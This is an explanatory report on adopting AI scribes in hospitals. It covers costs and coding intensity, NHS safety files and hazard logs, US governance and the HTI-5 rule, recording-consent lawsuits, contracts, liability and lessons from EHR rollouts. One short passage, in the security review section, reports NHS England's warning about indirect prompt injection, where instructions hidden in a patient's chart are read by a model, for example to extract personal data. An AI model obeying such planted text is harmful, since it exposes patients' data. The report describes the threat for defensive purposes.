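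Both explanations are probably true at different hospitals. The Peterson institute points out that even perfectly accurate coding can raise spending without changing anyone's treatment. Its executive director, Caroline Pearson, told Trang (2026) of STAT that insurers, investors and providers at the institute's January workshop privately agreed that scribes increase coding intensity. She also told Axios that there was not yet good data for 2025, when many more hospitals adopted scribes. A University of Minnesota study comparing Medicare claims across the country before and after adoption should help, and the researchers expected to finish it in December 2026 (McDill, 2026).

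### Why spending can rise when a hospital saves

When a hospital bills more for the same visits, insurers pay the difference. They then raise premiums, and patients who owe a percentage of each bill pay more directly. The hospital's finance department sees a good investment because these costs fall outside its budget. A hospital with a fixed budget can't recover the cost of a documentation tool this way and has to rely on the time saved.

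Some insurers have started to respond by using algorithms to lower the level of claims that look too high, a practice called downcoding, or by comparing doctors' billing with that of their peers, according to the Peterson institute. The AHA says insurers often downcode claims without reading the medical record, and that many reverse the decision on appeal. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state officials objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict them.

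Across-the-board cuts also hit hospitals that never bought a scribe, which are disproportionately small, rural and independent. These hospitals would lose revenue without having gained any, and would have a reason to buy a scribe just to recover it, even if it saves their clinicians little time. Participants in the Peterson workshop generally favoured adjusting prices, for example by paying less for high-level visits at practices whose coding jumps suddenly. If that happens, a hospital that justified its purchase with coding revenue could lose that revenue midway through the contract.

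### A business case for 100 clinicians

All prices in this example are invented. A US hospital buys a scribe for 100 clinicians, who each see patients for three eight-hour days a week, 46 weeks a year.

| Annual cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Licences, at $1,800 per clinician | $180,000 |
| Connection to the EHR, $90,000 spread over a three-year contract | $30,000 |
| Two reviewers checking 300 notes, 200 hours at $100 an hour | $20,000 |
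| Total | $230,000 |

The scribe saves each clinician 26 minutes of writing per clinic day, but reviewing its drafts takes 10 minutes, so the net saving is 16 minutes, as in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues. Over a year, the 100 clinicians save 3,680 hours. At $120 an hour, that time is worth $441,600, almost twice what the scribe costs.

But the hospital's pay bill stays the same, so whether it gets any money back depends on what happens to the 16 minutes.

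| What happens | Gain to the hospital | Result after costs | Extra cost to insurers and patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital counts the time at $120 an hour | $441,600 on paper | +$211,600 on paper | None |
| Other work absorbs the time | $0 | −$230,000 | None |
| Each clinician sees half a patient more a week | $230,000 | $0 | Payment for 2,300 more visits |
| Each clinician sees one patient more a week | $460,000 | +$230,000 | Payment for 4,600 more visits |
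| Clinicians rest, and one fewer resigns each year | $250,000 | +$20,000 | None |
| Other work absorbs the time, but coding intensity rises | $250,000 | +$20,000 | $250,000 for the same visits |

The visit rows assume that the hospital keeps $100 from each extra visit after paying for staff and supplies. Rotenstein and colleagues found about half an extra visit a week, which only just covers the cost. To do better, the hospital would have to combine the 48 minutes saved each week into one slot and open it for booking, because 16 spare minutes at the end of a day are too few to see a patient. Clinicians who were promised relief from paperwork may object.

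Letting clinicians rest in the time a scribe saves can be as sensible as having them see more patients. If replacing a clinician costs $250,000, preventing one resignation a year pays for the scribe. The trials measured exhaustion, not resignations, so this benefit is plausible but unproven. It would also require the hospital not to fill the saved time with extra visits.

In the coding row, the hospital gains $20,000 while insurers and patients pay $250,000 more for the same care. Most of that money goes to the software vendor. If insurers then cut payments by even a tenth of the increase, the hospital would lose money too.

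The gain on paper also depends on how many minutes the scribe saves. If it saved only 23 seconds per note, as Nabla did at UCLA, a clinician who writes 16 notes per clinic day would save about six minutes a day. Even if the hospital counted every minute saved, the time would be worth about $169,000, which is less than the scribe costs.

The hospital can improve the result by buying fewer licences. If it licensed only the 40 clinicians who use the scribe most, and each saw one more patient a week, costs would fall to $122,000 and the gain would be $184,000, leaving $62,000. This may be optimistic, because the heaviest users in a study may have had the most time to save.

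The easiest saving to verify comes from replacing something the hospital already pays for. At Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using paid virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35 after the health system introduced an AI scribe, and costs fell by $4.4 million, according to Afshar and Baumann. A hospital whose doctors type their own notes has no such expense to cut. Before signing a contract, it should decide which row of the table it is relying on and who will be responsible for achieving that result. It should also record note times, visits and coding levels for several months beforehand, then introduce the tool to clinicians in randomly ordered waves, so that those still waiting can serve as a control group.

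## Approving the tool inside the hospital

Once a hospital has a preferred product, test results and a budget, its reviewers have to decide whether staff may use the product with patients. English hospitals follow a set procedure for this, while US hospitals mostly design their own.

### The English procedure

NHS England tells hospitals to start by appointing a clinical safety officer. The *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) of ELFT, an NHS trust in east London, requires this officer to be an experienced clinician with a current professional registration. A clinician can judge how a mistake in a note would affect a patient, which an IT manager usually can't.

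The officer works with two safety files: the supplier writes one under the standard DCB0129, and the hospital writes the other under a companion standard, DCB0160. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the manufacturer assesses its software's risks and gives its findings to any health organisation considering the product. A hospital can therefore read the supplier's file before it signs a contract.

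A hospital that copies the supplier's file into its own hasn't assessed its own clinics. The supplier should know how often its model transcribes a drug name incorrectly, but it can't know that one hospital's letters go out the same evening without a secretary reading them, or that a busy clinic has only one good microphone.

Each file includes a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and the controls for each one. The safety case contains the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023) from BSMHFT, a mental health trust in Birmingham, the standard for hospitals covers modifying and retiring a system as well as installing it. So a hospital that switches on a scribe inside its existing EHR has to update its safety file, even though it has bought nothing new.

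The hospital must also complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which sets out what the tool records, why, on what legal basis, who else handles the data and how long each party keeps it. The answers may differ for the audio, the transcript and the draft. A good DPIA also covers companies the patient may not know are involved, such as the cloud provider that runs the language model for the vendor.

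The same review should cover security. NHS England warns about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, for example to extract personal data. The danger is probably greater for tools that draft from the existing record (level 3), because anyone who can add a document to a patient's chart can add text that the model will read.

A hospital may run a pilot for up to four months, but it and the supplier must still meet all of these requirements. NHS England also expects the hospital to consult its integrated care board, the regional NHS body that plans and funds services, before the pilot begins. The four-month limit prevents a trial from becoming permanent without approval. It allows enough time to collect a few hundred test notes, but not to find out whether fewer doctors resign. The hospital should set the end date in advance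 and switch the tool off on that date if nobody has made a decision.

The procedure is a lot of work for a small team. NHS England promised example hazard logs and safety cases for early 2026, but in its July guidance it still described the templates as in development. It refers hospitals without the necessary skills to their integrated care board. The two standards may also change. The NHS announced a review of both on its *Clinical Risk Management* page, and the consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

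### One hazard from start to finish

In an invented example, a dermatologist recommends hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for an elderly man's itching. The AI scribe transcribes this as "hydralazine", a drug that lowers blood pressure, and drafts a letter asking the man's general practitioner to prescribe it. The hospital expects to send 50,000 scribe-drafted letters a year. In its test, 3 of 300 drafts named the wrong drug.

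| Part of the hazard log entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A letter names a drug the doctor did not recommend. |
| Causes | Similar drug names, background noise, or a model that substitutes a more common drug |
| Possible harm | The patient takes the wrong drug and goes without the right one. Here, low blood pressure could cause a fall and a broken hip. |
| Existing controls | The doctor reviews the letter, and the GP practice checks it before prescribing. |
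| Likelihood with existing controls | About one serious injury a year |
| New control | The doctor picks the drug from the EHR's medicines list, and the software copies that entry into the letter. |
| Remaining risk | About one serious injury in ten years |
| Owner and next check | The lead dermatologist, who arranges a check of another 300 letters after the change |

The estimate of one injury a year comes from multiplying several rates. An error rate of 1% means 500 wrong drafts a year. If doctors miss a fifth of them, 100 wrong letters go out. If GP practices catch nine in ten of those, ten patients take the wrong drug. If one in ten of these patients comes to serious harm, there is one injury a year. A new control that prevents 90% of the wrong drafts reduces every later number by 90%.

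Most of these numbers are guesses. Only the 1% comes from a test, and with three errors in 300 drafts, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. If doctors miss 60% of the errors instead of 20%, the estimate rises to three injuries a year. The calculation also assumes that the two checks are independent, but a mistake plausible enough to get past the dermatologist may well get past a GP who never heard the conversation. A safety officer should vary each number and see whether the decision changes.

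The medicines list is a useful control because it doesn't depend on the scribe's transcription. Reminding doctors to read their letters carefully is a weaker control because it relies on a tired doctor's attention at the end of a clinic. The list makes a wrong drug less likely but no less harmful, so the hospital should lower its likelihood rating and leave the severity rating unchanged.

The new control creates another hazard, because hydralazine and hydroxyzine sit close together in an alphabetical list and a doctor can click on the wrong one. The log needs a separate entry for this, perhaps with a control that shows what each drug is for. The scribe might still write the wrong name in the body of the letter, so the software should flag any drug there that doesn't match the selected one.

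Someone then has to accept the remaining risk, restrict how the tool is used, or refuse it. At ELFT, a change control board that includes the clinical safety officer reviews the safety case report, the hazard log and any safety events. The dermatology clinic might decide to use the scribe for notes but not for letters that start a patient on a new drug.

### What US hospitals do instead

The United States has no national equivalent of NHS England's supplier registry or of the hospital's safety file. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that it is unclear who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. Many hospitals have therefore set up AI committees, which usually include clinicians, IT and security staff, lawyers and privacy officers. When a department asks to use a tool, the committee reviews the vendor's documents,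 decides how much testing the tool needs and sets conditions for its use.

The main national guide for these committees is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, issued it on 17 September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and companies (Duane Morris, *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance*, 2025). The guide has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

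The guidance is voluntary. In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification for hospitals, and CHAI published detailed playbooks to go with it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman says the certification assesses how a hospital governs AI and doesn't cover individual products or uses. A certified hospital should have a committee and a process for governing AI, but the certificate doesn't show that its AI scribe writes accurate notes.

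### Who tests locally, and who can't afford to

Surveys suggest that many US hospitals check AI tools on their own patients, but the surveys cover predictive models, such as sepsis alerts, not documentation tools. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals in Health Affairs. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Local testing was more common among hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models.

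The health department's 2024 survey found higher figures, with about four in five users reporting some evaluation for accuracy and about three in four for bias. Testing may have become more common, but a hospital can truthfully report an evaluation after a brief look at one model. Full local tests are probably rarer for scribes, because a reviewer has to listen to a recording instead of comparing a score with an outcome.

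Testing has a large fixed cost, which explains much of the gap between rich and poor hospitals. In the invented business case for 100 clinicians, checking 300 notes cost $20,000, or $200 per clinician. A rural hospital with eight clinicians would need to check as many notes to reach the same confidence, at $2,500 per clinician. The $20,000 total would be more than the $14,400 it would pay for a year of licences at the same prices.

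A small hospital can save money by sharing a test with similar hospitals, or by asking a larger neighbour for its results and checking only what differs locally. Either option requires contracts that let hospitals share their findings.

### The federal disclosure rule is ending

Until now, AI committees could get some of their evidence through a federal rule. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified EHR software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include who developed and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the rule affected most of the market.

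On 26 October 2026 the health department's technology office finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes this requirement. The office, which published its earlier surveys as ASTP, has returned to its older name, ONC. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's review of whether the rule followed the required procedure. HTI-5 removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Vendors will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools, for example by watching for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy after release, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

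ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients, that the cost of producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. It estimated savings of $1.55 billion, mostly from lower compliance costs for developers.

Most people who commented on the change opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an opinion piece. Some pointed out that the main readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. This is a good objection, because a committee comparing two vendors can use a description of the training data, even though a nurse on a night shift has no use for it. ONC's evidence about clinicians doesn't show that committees ignored the cards. Its alternatives don't replace the cards, since the FDA doesn't review many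 decision support tools and the duties in the nondiscrimination rule fall on hospitals.

Buyers of documentation tools lose less than buyers of sepsis alerts. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the old definition, under which a predictive tool had to support decision-making by producing something like a prediction, classification, recommendation or analysis. A risk score clearly fits and a chart summary might, but a scribe that only drafts a note is much harder to fit. The disclosure duty also fell on makers of certified software, so a separate scribe company may never have had to disclose anything.

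Hospitals can still get the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase agreement and requiring new answers with every model update. A large health system could probably insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may do better to join a purchasing group.

### Recording patients

English hospitals generally don't need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe in that patient's own care, according to NHS England's April 2026 guidance, which drew on advice from the data protection regulator and the National Data Guardian (Digital Health, *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, 2026). Hospitals still have to be open about using one. Before the recording starts, NHS England wants them to explain what the tool records, what it produces and who will use the result, so that patients can object.

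A notice in the waiting room isn't enough on its own for a conversation about a miscarriage or domestic violence, and the guidance also mentions speaking to patients directly. Permission to use the audio for a patient's care doesn't automatically cover other uses, and the hospital needs a separate legal basis if the vendor wants to train its model on recordings.

Some American states have stricter laws on recording. Federal privacy law lets a hospital share patient data with a vendor under a suitable contract, but it doesn't override these state laws. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording, and people recorded unlawfully can claim $5,000 for each violation.

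In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action in San Diego against Sharp HealthCare, which used Abridge's scribe. He alleged that Sharp had recorded his visit without his knowledge, and that his medical record falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed. According to an estimate in the complaint, Sharp might have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Damages of $5,000 per patient would total $500 million, although privacy settlements are usually far smaller. Other patients brought a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in 2026.

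These are allegations, but the one about the false consent statement should worry any hospital. If a template or language model adds "patient consented to recording" to every note, the sentence is not evidence of consent, and it is false whenever a doctor forgets to ask. The hospital should require clinicians to record the patient's answer as a separate step, keep the microphone off until they have done so, and test whether the software can produce a consent statement when nobody has asked.

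### Unapproved tools

An unapproved scribe can do more damage than an approved one with flaws. On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital held a virtual meeting to discuss liver patients. A physician who had left the hospital the year before was still on the invitation list under his personal email address. He had recently installed Otter, a consumer transcription tool, and given it access to his calendar. Its bot joined the meeting without him, recorded it, and emailed notes containing information about seven patients to 65 people on the list, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

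A faster AI committee review of Otter could not have prevented this, because the physician had already left the staff. The hospital needed ordinary controls: removing departing staff from meeting invitations, sending invitations only to hospital email addresses, and having the host admit each participant. Hospitals should add this scenario to the hazard log for any approved scribe that can join online meetings.

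Among current staff, slow approval is a more likely cause of unapproved use. A consumer scribe takes a few minutes to install, and the doctor who uses it gets home earlier that day. The risks fall mainly on patients and the hospital, and the doctor may never see them. If the approved alternative is a year away, some doctors won't wait. A long review can leave patients less protected than a shorter one, because in the meantime they are treated by doctors using tools with no contract, safety file or connection to the EHR.

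The risk that staff may use unapproved tools is a reason to speed up the approval process without removing the checks. A committee can publish a date for its decision and handle low-risk uses first, such as a transcription tool that stores nothing. It can also offer a supervised pilot to the clinicians who are most likely to use a tool without approval. Staff who admit to using an unapproved tool should get help moving to an approved one, or others will keep quiet. The hospital should also publish an easy-to-find list of approved tools.

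### Contract terms

Many of the controls in a safety file depend on the supplier's cooperation, and the hospital has the most leverage before it signs.

| Term | What to ask for | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Intended purpose, validation results by specialty, known limits and, in England, the supplier's full safety file | The committee approves a product on the strength of a sales presentation. |
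| Audit rights | Access to recordings, transcripts, untouched drafts and error logs, and permission to share findings with other hospitals | The vendor deletes the audio, or its terms forbid publication, so nobody can show how often the notes are wrong. |
| Notice and retesting at updates | Advance notice of any change to the model or its instructions, time to retest, and a right to refuse or suspend the new version | The hospital tests one model in March and uses a different one in June. |
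| Limits on data reuse | No training on patients' data without separate written permission, with the same limits on subcontractors | Recordings made for treatment end up in a commercial product. |
| Liability | An indemnity for harm caused by software errors, a realistic cap and proof of insurance | The hospital wins its case against a supplier that can't pay. |
| Exit | Export of all data in a usable format, proof of deletion, and a right to leave if the product fails a retest or the company changes hands | The hospital keeps paying for a tool it no longer trusts. |

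Vendors are most likely to resist the terms on updates. Many run a single version of their software for all customers, and the company that supplies the language model may retire old models, so a vendor may be unable to keep one hospital on an old one. A workable compromise is a fixed notice period, a set of test recordings that the hospital can run through the new version, and a right to stop using and paying for the tool if the new version does worse. An urgent security fix may have to skip the notice period, but the hospital can retest the tool afterwards.

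Audit rights are only useful to a hospital that exercises them. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which software helps decide whether Medicare will cover a treatment, shows the value of checking vendors. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from records released in October. They are available because someone kept the AI's answer as well as the final one, and a hospital should likewise keep an AI scribe's drafts as well as the final notes.

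Promises about service should also include numbers. NHS England gives 99.9% availability as an example, which still allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year. If all of that downtime fell on one working day, every clinic that day would need another way to write its notes.

### The hospital's duty of care in England

A contract can require a supplier to reimburse the hospital, but it can't remove the hospital's responsibility to the patient. Under English law a hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, which means it is still liable if the people it hires to do the work are negligent. The leading modern case is *Woodland v Essex County Council*, in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the education authority's duty covered the lesson, and named hospital patients as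 a typical example of people owed such a duty.

Under the duty, a patient still has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. It is uncertain how this applies when a language model gets a word wrong. A court might find negligence in the doctor's review, the hospital's decision to approve the tool or the supplier's design. NHS England describes liability for AI as largely uncharted, with little case law. It expects that responsibility may fall to the trust if no other party is clearly liable or the supplier's insurance is too small.

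Suppose the man with the itch takes hydralazine, faints, breaks his hip and successfully claims £300,000 from the trust. He doesn't have to work out whether the microphone, the model or the dermatologist was at fault. The NHS can then pursue the supplier. But if the contract caps the supplier's liability for such claims at one year's fees, say £60,000, the NHS pays the other £240,000 even if the supplier caused the whole problem.

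The safety file also gives a trust evidence that it took reasonable care if it tested the scribe, found the drug-name error and introduced the medicines list. If the trust logged the error but did nothing, the file is evidence that it knew about the hazard.

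## Going live, and what electronic record transitions teach

An approved tool still has to work in a full clinic, connected to the hospital's other systems. Researchers have published little about how hospitals introduce scribes. Most of the evidence on going live comes from larger changes, namely new EHRs and computerised ordering, in which doctors order drugs and tests on a screen instead of on paper. Several of these went badly enough for official reviewers to investigate.

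### Lost orders at US veterans' hospitals

In 2018 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) signed a contract for a new EHR with Cerner, now Oracle Health (Becker's Hospital Review, *VA to rollout Oracle EHR at 4 facilities*). By 2022 the project was worth more than $21 billion (Nextgov, *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says*, 2022). A hospital in Spokane, Washington, was the first to switch, on 24 October 2020.

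To order a scan there, a doctor had to choose a location from a drop-down list, which included locations the software had not matched to that kind of order. If the doctor picked one of these, the EHR accepted the order, so the doctor had no reason to think anything was wrong. But the order went to a list called the unknown queue, which hospital staff couldn't see and didn't know about. The department's inspector general describes the fault in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (VA OIG, 2022). Between October 2020 and June 2021, more than 11,000 orders failed to arrive, about 77% of them for radiology.

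The problem first showed when patients asked about scans that nobody had booked. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician told Cerner that orders were being lost, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. VA clinicians later assessed 1,286 cases and identified 149 harmful events, two of them major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got a follow-up psychiatric appointment and was hospitalized after calling a crisis line.

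The repairs were slow. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021, 11 months after the technician's report, and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. Until March 2022 VA staff couldn't list the queue themselves, so they relied on a daily report from Cerner, then cancelled and re-entered each order by hand. In June 2022 the head of the EHR programme told the inspector general that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspector general's staff had checked that morning and found 522.

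VA's deputy secretary disputed the findings. He blamed human error for most unfilled orders and objected to counting the radiology ones. The inspector general had the better argument, because VA's old EHR warned doctors about an invalid order and stopped them from signing it, whereas the new one let them sign without a warning. The count of harms is less certain, since it came from VA's own clinicians and the inspector general did not verify it.

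The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone had warned VA. According to Cerner's records, a VA leader approved using the queue in January 2020, but that leader denied knowing about it, and VA could not produce the email cited in those records. A hospital buying any connected software should ask the supplier in writing what happens to an item the software can't deliver, and who can see it.

VA OIG also found that Spokane's move had carried inaccurate medication lists into the new record and that the ordering process wrongly discontinued some drugs. Another of its reports describes problems with tracking and resolving the faults that staff reported through the ticket system.

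VA paused further deployments in April 2023. In a press release about the planned restart, the department credited the pause with critical improvements to the system and greater trust among veterans (VA, 2024). Deployments resumed on 11 April 2026, when four Michigan health systems switched to the new record. VA's *The RoundUP*, a staff bulletin, reports that the switch brought in over 10,000 new users and moved 449 interfaces, the connections through which systems exchange data, and that the technical work finished on time or early. As the unknown queue showed, finishing technical work on time doesn't guarantee that orders arrive.

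Michigan was the first of 13 Oracle EHR deployments that VA planned for 2026, according to Healthcare Dive. The system reached three Indiana medical centres in August (Hughes, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*). VA plans to double the pace in 2027. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that federal auditors still can't verify the department's $56.5 billion cost estimate.

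The association of VA physicians and dentists has asked for another pause, with independent safety reviews and repairs at the hospitals already using the system before any others switch to it (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause*). A former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). Even without that allegation, the association's request is easy to justify after Spokane.

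### Norway's shared record, and the Danish warning

Central Norway signed a contract with Epic in 2019 for Helseplattformen, a single record meant for hospitals, municipal care services and general practitioners. The city of Trondheim began using it in 2022, and St. Olavs, the region's university hospital, followed on 12 November that year.

Over the next 14 months St. Olavs kept finding new faults. Discharge summaries and referrals didn't arrive or arrived with content missing, staff failed to follow up radiology results, and the medication functions worked badly. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen (2024), found that monthly reports of patient-related incidents at the hospital were 40% higher than before, though most incidents had no serious consequences. The national health supervisor received 43 alerts about serious events in which the system may have played a part. In an April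 2024 survey, 84% of the hospital's doctors and 64% of its nurses said the system made patients less safe. In September the hospital told the supervisor that the risk was back to its earlier level, partly because staff were still checking for errors and working around them.

Many of the faults were already known. Trondheim's staff had run into problems with electronic messages between the city, the hospital and general practitioners, and the city had reported them. Trondheim kommunerevisjon, the city auditor, reports in *Helseplattformen i Trondheim kommune* (2024) that the company running the platform dealt with them only after the hospital went live. The city's own investigations found delayed care but no serious harm. However, general practitioners told the auditors that some seriously ill patients had a worse prognosis as a result.

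The national auditors' presentation *Undersøkelsen av Helseplattformen i Midt-Norge* (Riksrevisjonen, 2024) explains why nobody stopped the launch. The hospital put patient safety first, the platform company put time and cost first, and the regional health authority wanted each risk handled at the lowest possible level. Each board heard about the risks, but no one combined the assessments.

Norway also had a precedent in eastern Denmark, where hospitals had been using Sundhedsplatformen, their version of Epic's system, since 2016. Danish and Finnish clinicians had met many of the same difficulties. In Trondheim, delays forced building, testing and training to overlap, which the project had been warned against based on Danish and Finnish experience. The limited testing missed important faults. Staff trained on unfinished screens, and many didn't recognise the system when they started using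 it. Danish users may not have got used to theirs either. A Norwegian doctors' association told parliament in 2026 that only two in ten were satisfied after ten years, but the association opposes Helseplattformen's current form, so that figure needs some caution.

The next Norwegian launch, at the hospital trust in Møre og Romsdal in April 2024, had fewer problems than the one at St. Olavs. The trust had wanted to delay it by two years because it judged in late 2023 that the system was very likely to be a serious threat to patient safety (Oslo Economics' *Innføring av Helseplattformen i Helse Møre og Romsdal HF* (2024)). The auditors attribute the smoother launch to better testing, training and risk assessment, and to the experience St. Olavs passed on. The trust also received the product after others had spent 17 months repairing it.

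By then it was very hard to go back. In October 2024 the health minister ruled out scrapping the system, citing the region's view that this would cost billions and take years, with no guarantee of a better system (Digi.no's *Helseministeren åpner ikke for å skrote Helseplattformen*). Consultants later estimated that replacing it would cost 14.2 billion kroner over about seven years, and the regional authority's board paper advised against replacing it now (Helse Midt-Norge's *Innspill til Helse- og omsorgsdepartementet om representantforslaget om å avvikle Helseplattformen* (2026)).

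That figure includes 2.7 billion kroner for writing down money the region has already spent. That money is gone whether or not the region switches, so it shouldn't count as a reason to stay. According to Stortinget's *Innst. 328 S* (2026), a parliamentary committee report, the business school BI argued that the total also contains costs the region would pay under any option. Committee members who favour a phase-out put the cost of introducing a new system nearer 5 billion.

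Leaving would still mean that clinicians have to learn another system, two systems run side by side for a time, and patients go through another risky transition. Even the harshest critics who gave evidence to the committee advised against a quick exit. The municipalities are also fairly content with the system now, and patient representatives don't want to go back to carrying information between hospital and home care themselves.

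### The same software in two children's hospitals

In October 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced Cerner's computerised ordering system across the whole hospital in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, found that the death rate then rose among children transferred there for specialist care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change, with a plausible range of 1.94 to 5.55.

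The researchers had expected deaths to fall. An earlier study at the same hospital had found fewer harmful drug events after the new system arrived, so a hospital that measured only drug errors would have called the launch a success.

The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006), a review of the study, lists several ways in which the new system could have delayed treatment:

- Staff could no longer enter orders for a child who was still on the way, because the child wasn't yet in the system.
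- There were no working order sets, the prepared bundles that let a doctor order standard treatment in one step.
- A nurse had to activate each order, and the pharmacy had to process it, before the drug was available.
- Doctors and nurses spent time at a computer instead of at the bedside.
- The system sometimes seemed to freeze.

An intensive care unit in Seattle then installed the same system, after its leaders met Pittsburgh's to find out what had gone wrong. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) describes what the unit did differently. The unit used standard order sets, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Deaths did not rise in the following 13 months. The Seattle researchers also found no rise when they compared 13 months before with five months after,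 as Pittsburgh had, or when they looked at transferred children separately.

Preparation may have prevented a similar rise in deaths in Seattle, but two before-and-after studies can't establish that. Children arriving in Pittsburgh between October and March may have been sicker than those arriving over a full year, although a comparison of matching five-month periods still found more deaths. Han and colleagues warned that their design could not show cause and effect.

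The larger problem is that the hospital changed several things at once. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) pointed out in a letter to the journal, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, that Pittsburgh had also moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, separated nurses from doctors while orders were being written, and changed people's roles throughout the hospital. Any of these changes could have slowed treatment, and a study of deaths before and after that October can't separate their effects from the software's.

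In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven specialists in ordering systems compared the two studies and called them "almost non-comparable" because their designs and launches differed so much. They concluded that results often depend more on the organisation than on the technology. This is probably right, since both hospitals used the same product, and the product alone can't explain why deaths rose in one of them.

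Results at most other hospitals look more like Seattle's. *Mortality before and after initiation* found no increase in deaths after computerised ordering, with the odds of death 0.71 times what they were before (range 0.32 to 1.57). In *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a systematic review of 32 EHR studies, nine studies found fewer deaths, 21 found no significant effect and two found more. These results are good news about EHRs in general, but a hospital can't tell from them whether deaths will rise after its own launch.

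### How the same failures could happen with a documentation tool

**Text lost at the interface.** A scribe's note usually passes through at least one interface on its way to the EHR. Suppose the doctor in the knee clinic approves a note, the scribe shows it as sent, and the EHR rejects it because the appointment has been rescheduled. If the EHR records the rejection only in a log that nobody reads, the hospital has an unknown queue of undelivered notes, and the doctor finds out only when the patient comes back and the note is missing.

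To catch missing notes, someone, or a script, should compare the number of notes clinicians approved in the scribe with the number that arrived in the EHR every evening, and staff should look for any missing ones that night. Norway's letters with missing content show that counting isn't enough, so the script should also check that the text is the same at both ends. A failed delivery should go back to the clinician who approved the note, because that person knows what it said.

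A note may end up in the wrong chart if a doctor who is running late opens the next patient's chart while the scribe is still recording the previous visit. Some software may file the note under the chart that was open when the recording began, some under the one open when it ends, and the doctor may not know which. A direct connection to the EHR removes the risk of pasting a note into the wrong record, but it doesn't prevent this error. The software should link the note to the patient when recording starts, show the patient's name on the draft, and prevent the note from being filed in any other chart.

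Pittsburgh's old process had let staff prepare for a child before the child arrived, and apparently nobody tested what would happen without it. Documentation has hidden steps like this too. When a doctor types the plan during the visit, the nurse next door may be able to start on the blood tests. With a scribe, the plan may sit in an unapproved draft until the end of the clinic, so the nurse has to wait. A secretary who types dictated letters may also be the person who notices that a follow-up appointment was never booked. The hospital should ask everyone who reads or handles the notes what they use them for, and include them in the rehearsal.

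A hospital replacing its EHR has some reason to switch quickly, because running two records in parallel is itself dangerous. A scribe can be introduced gradually, with one clinic using it while the next one types, but Vanderbilt launched its scribe on a single day. The launch may have gone smoothly, but a fault in the connection to the EHR would have affected every clinician using the scribe. A hospital that changes its note templates, coding software and secretaries' duties in the same month would also be in Pittsburgh's position, unable to tell which change caused a problem.

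An AI scribe that fails during a clinic leaves the doctor with half a recording and no notes. Drafts that arrive hours later, after the connection returns, could duplicate or overwrite what the doctor typed in the meantime. The hospital can test for these problems by switching the tool off during a clinic and checking that every patient has one complete note by the evening. The staff agree to the test beforehand but aren't told which day it will happen.

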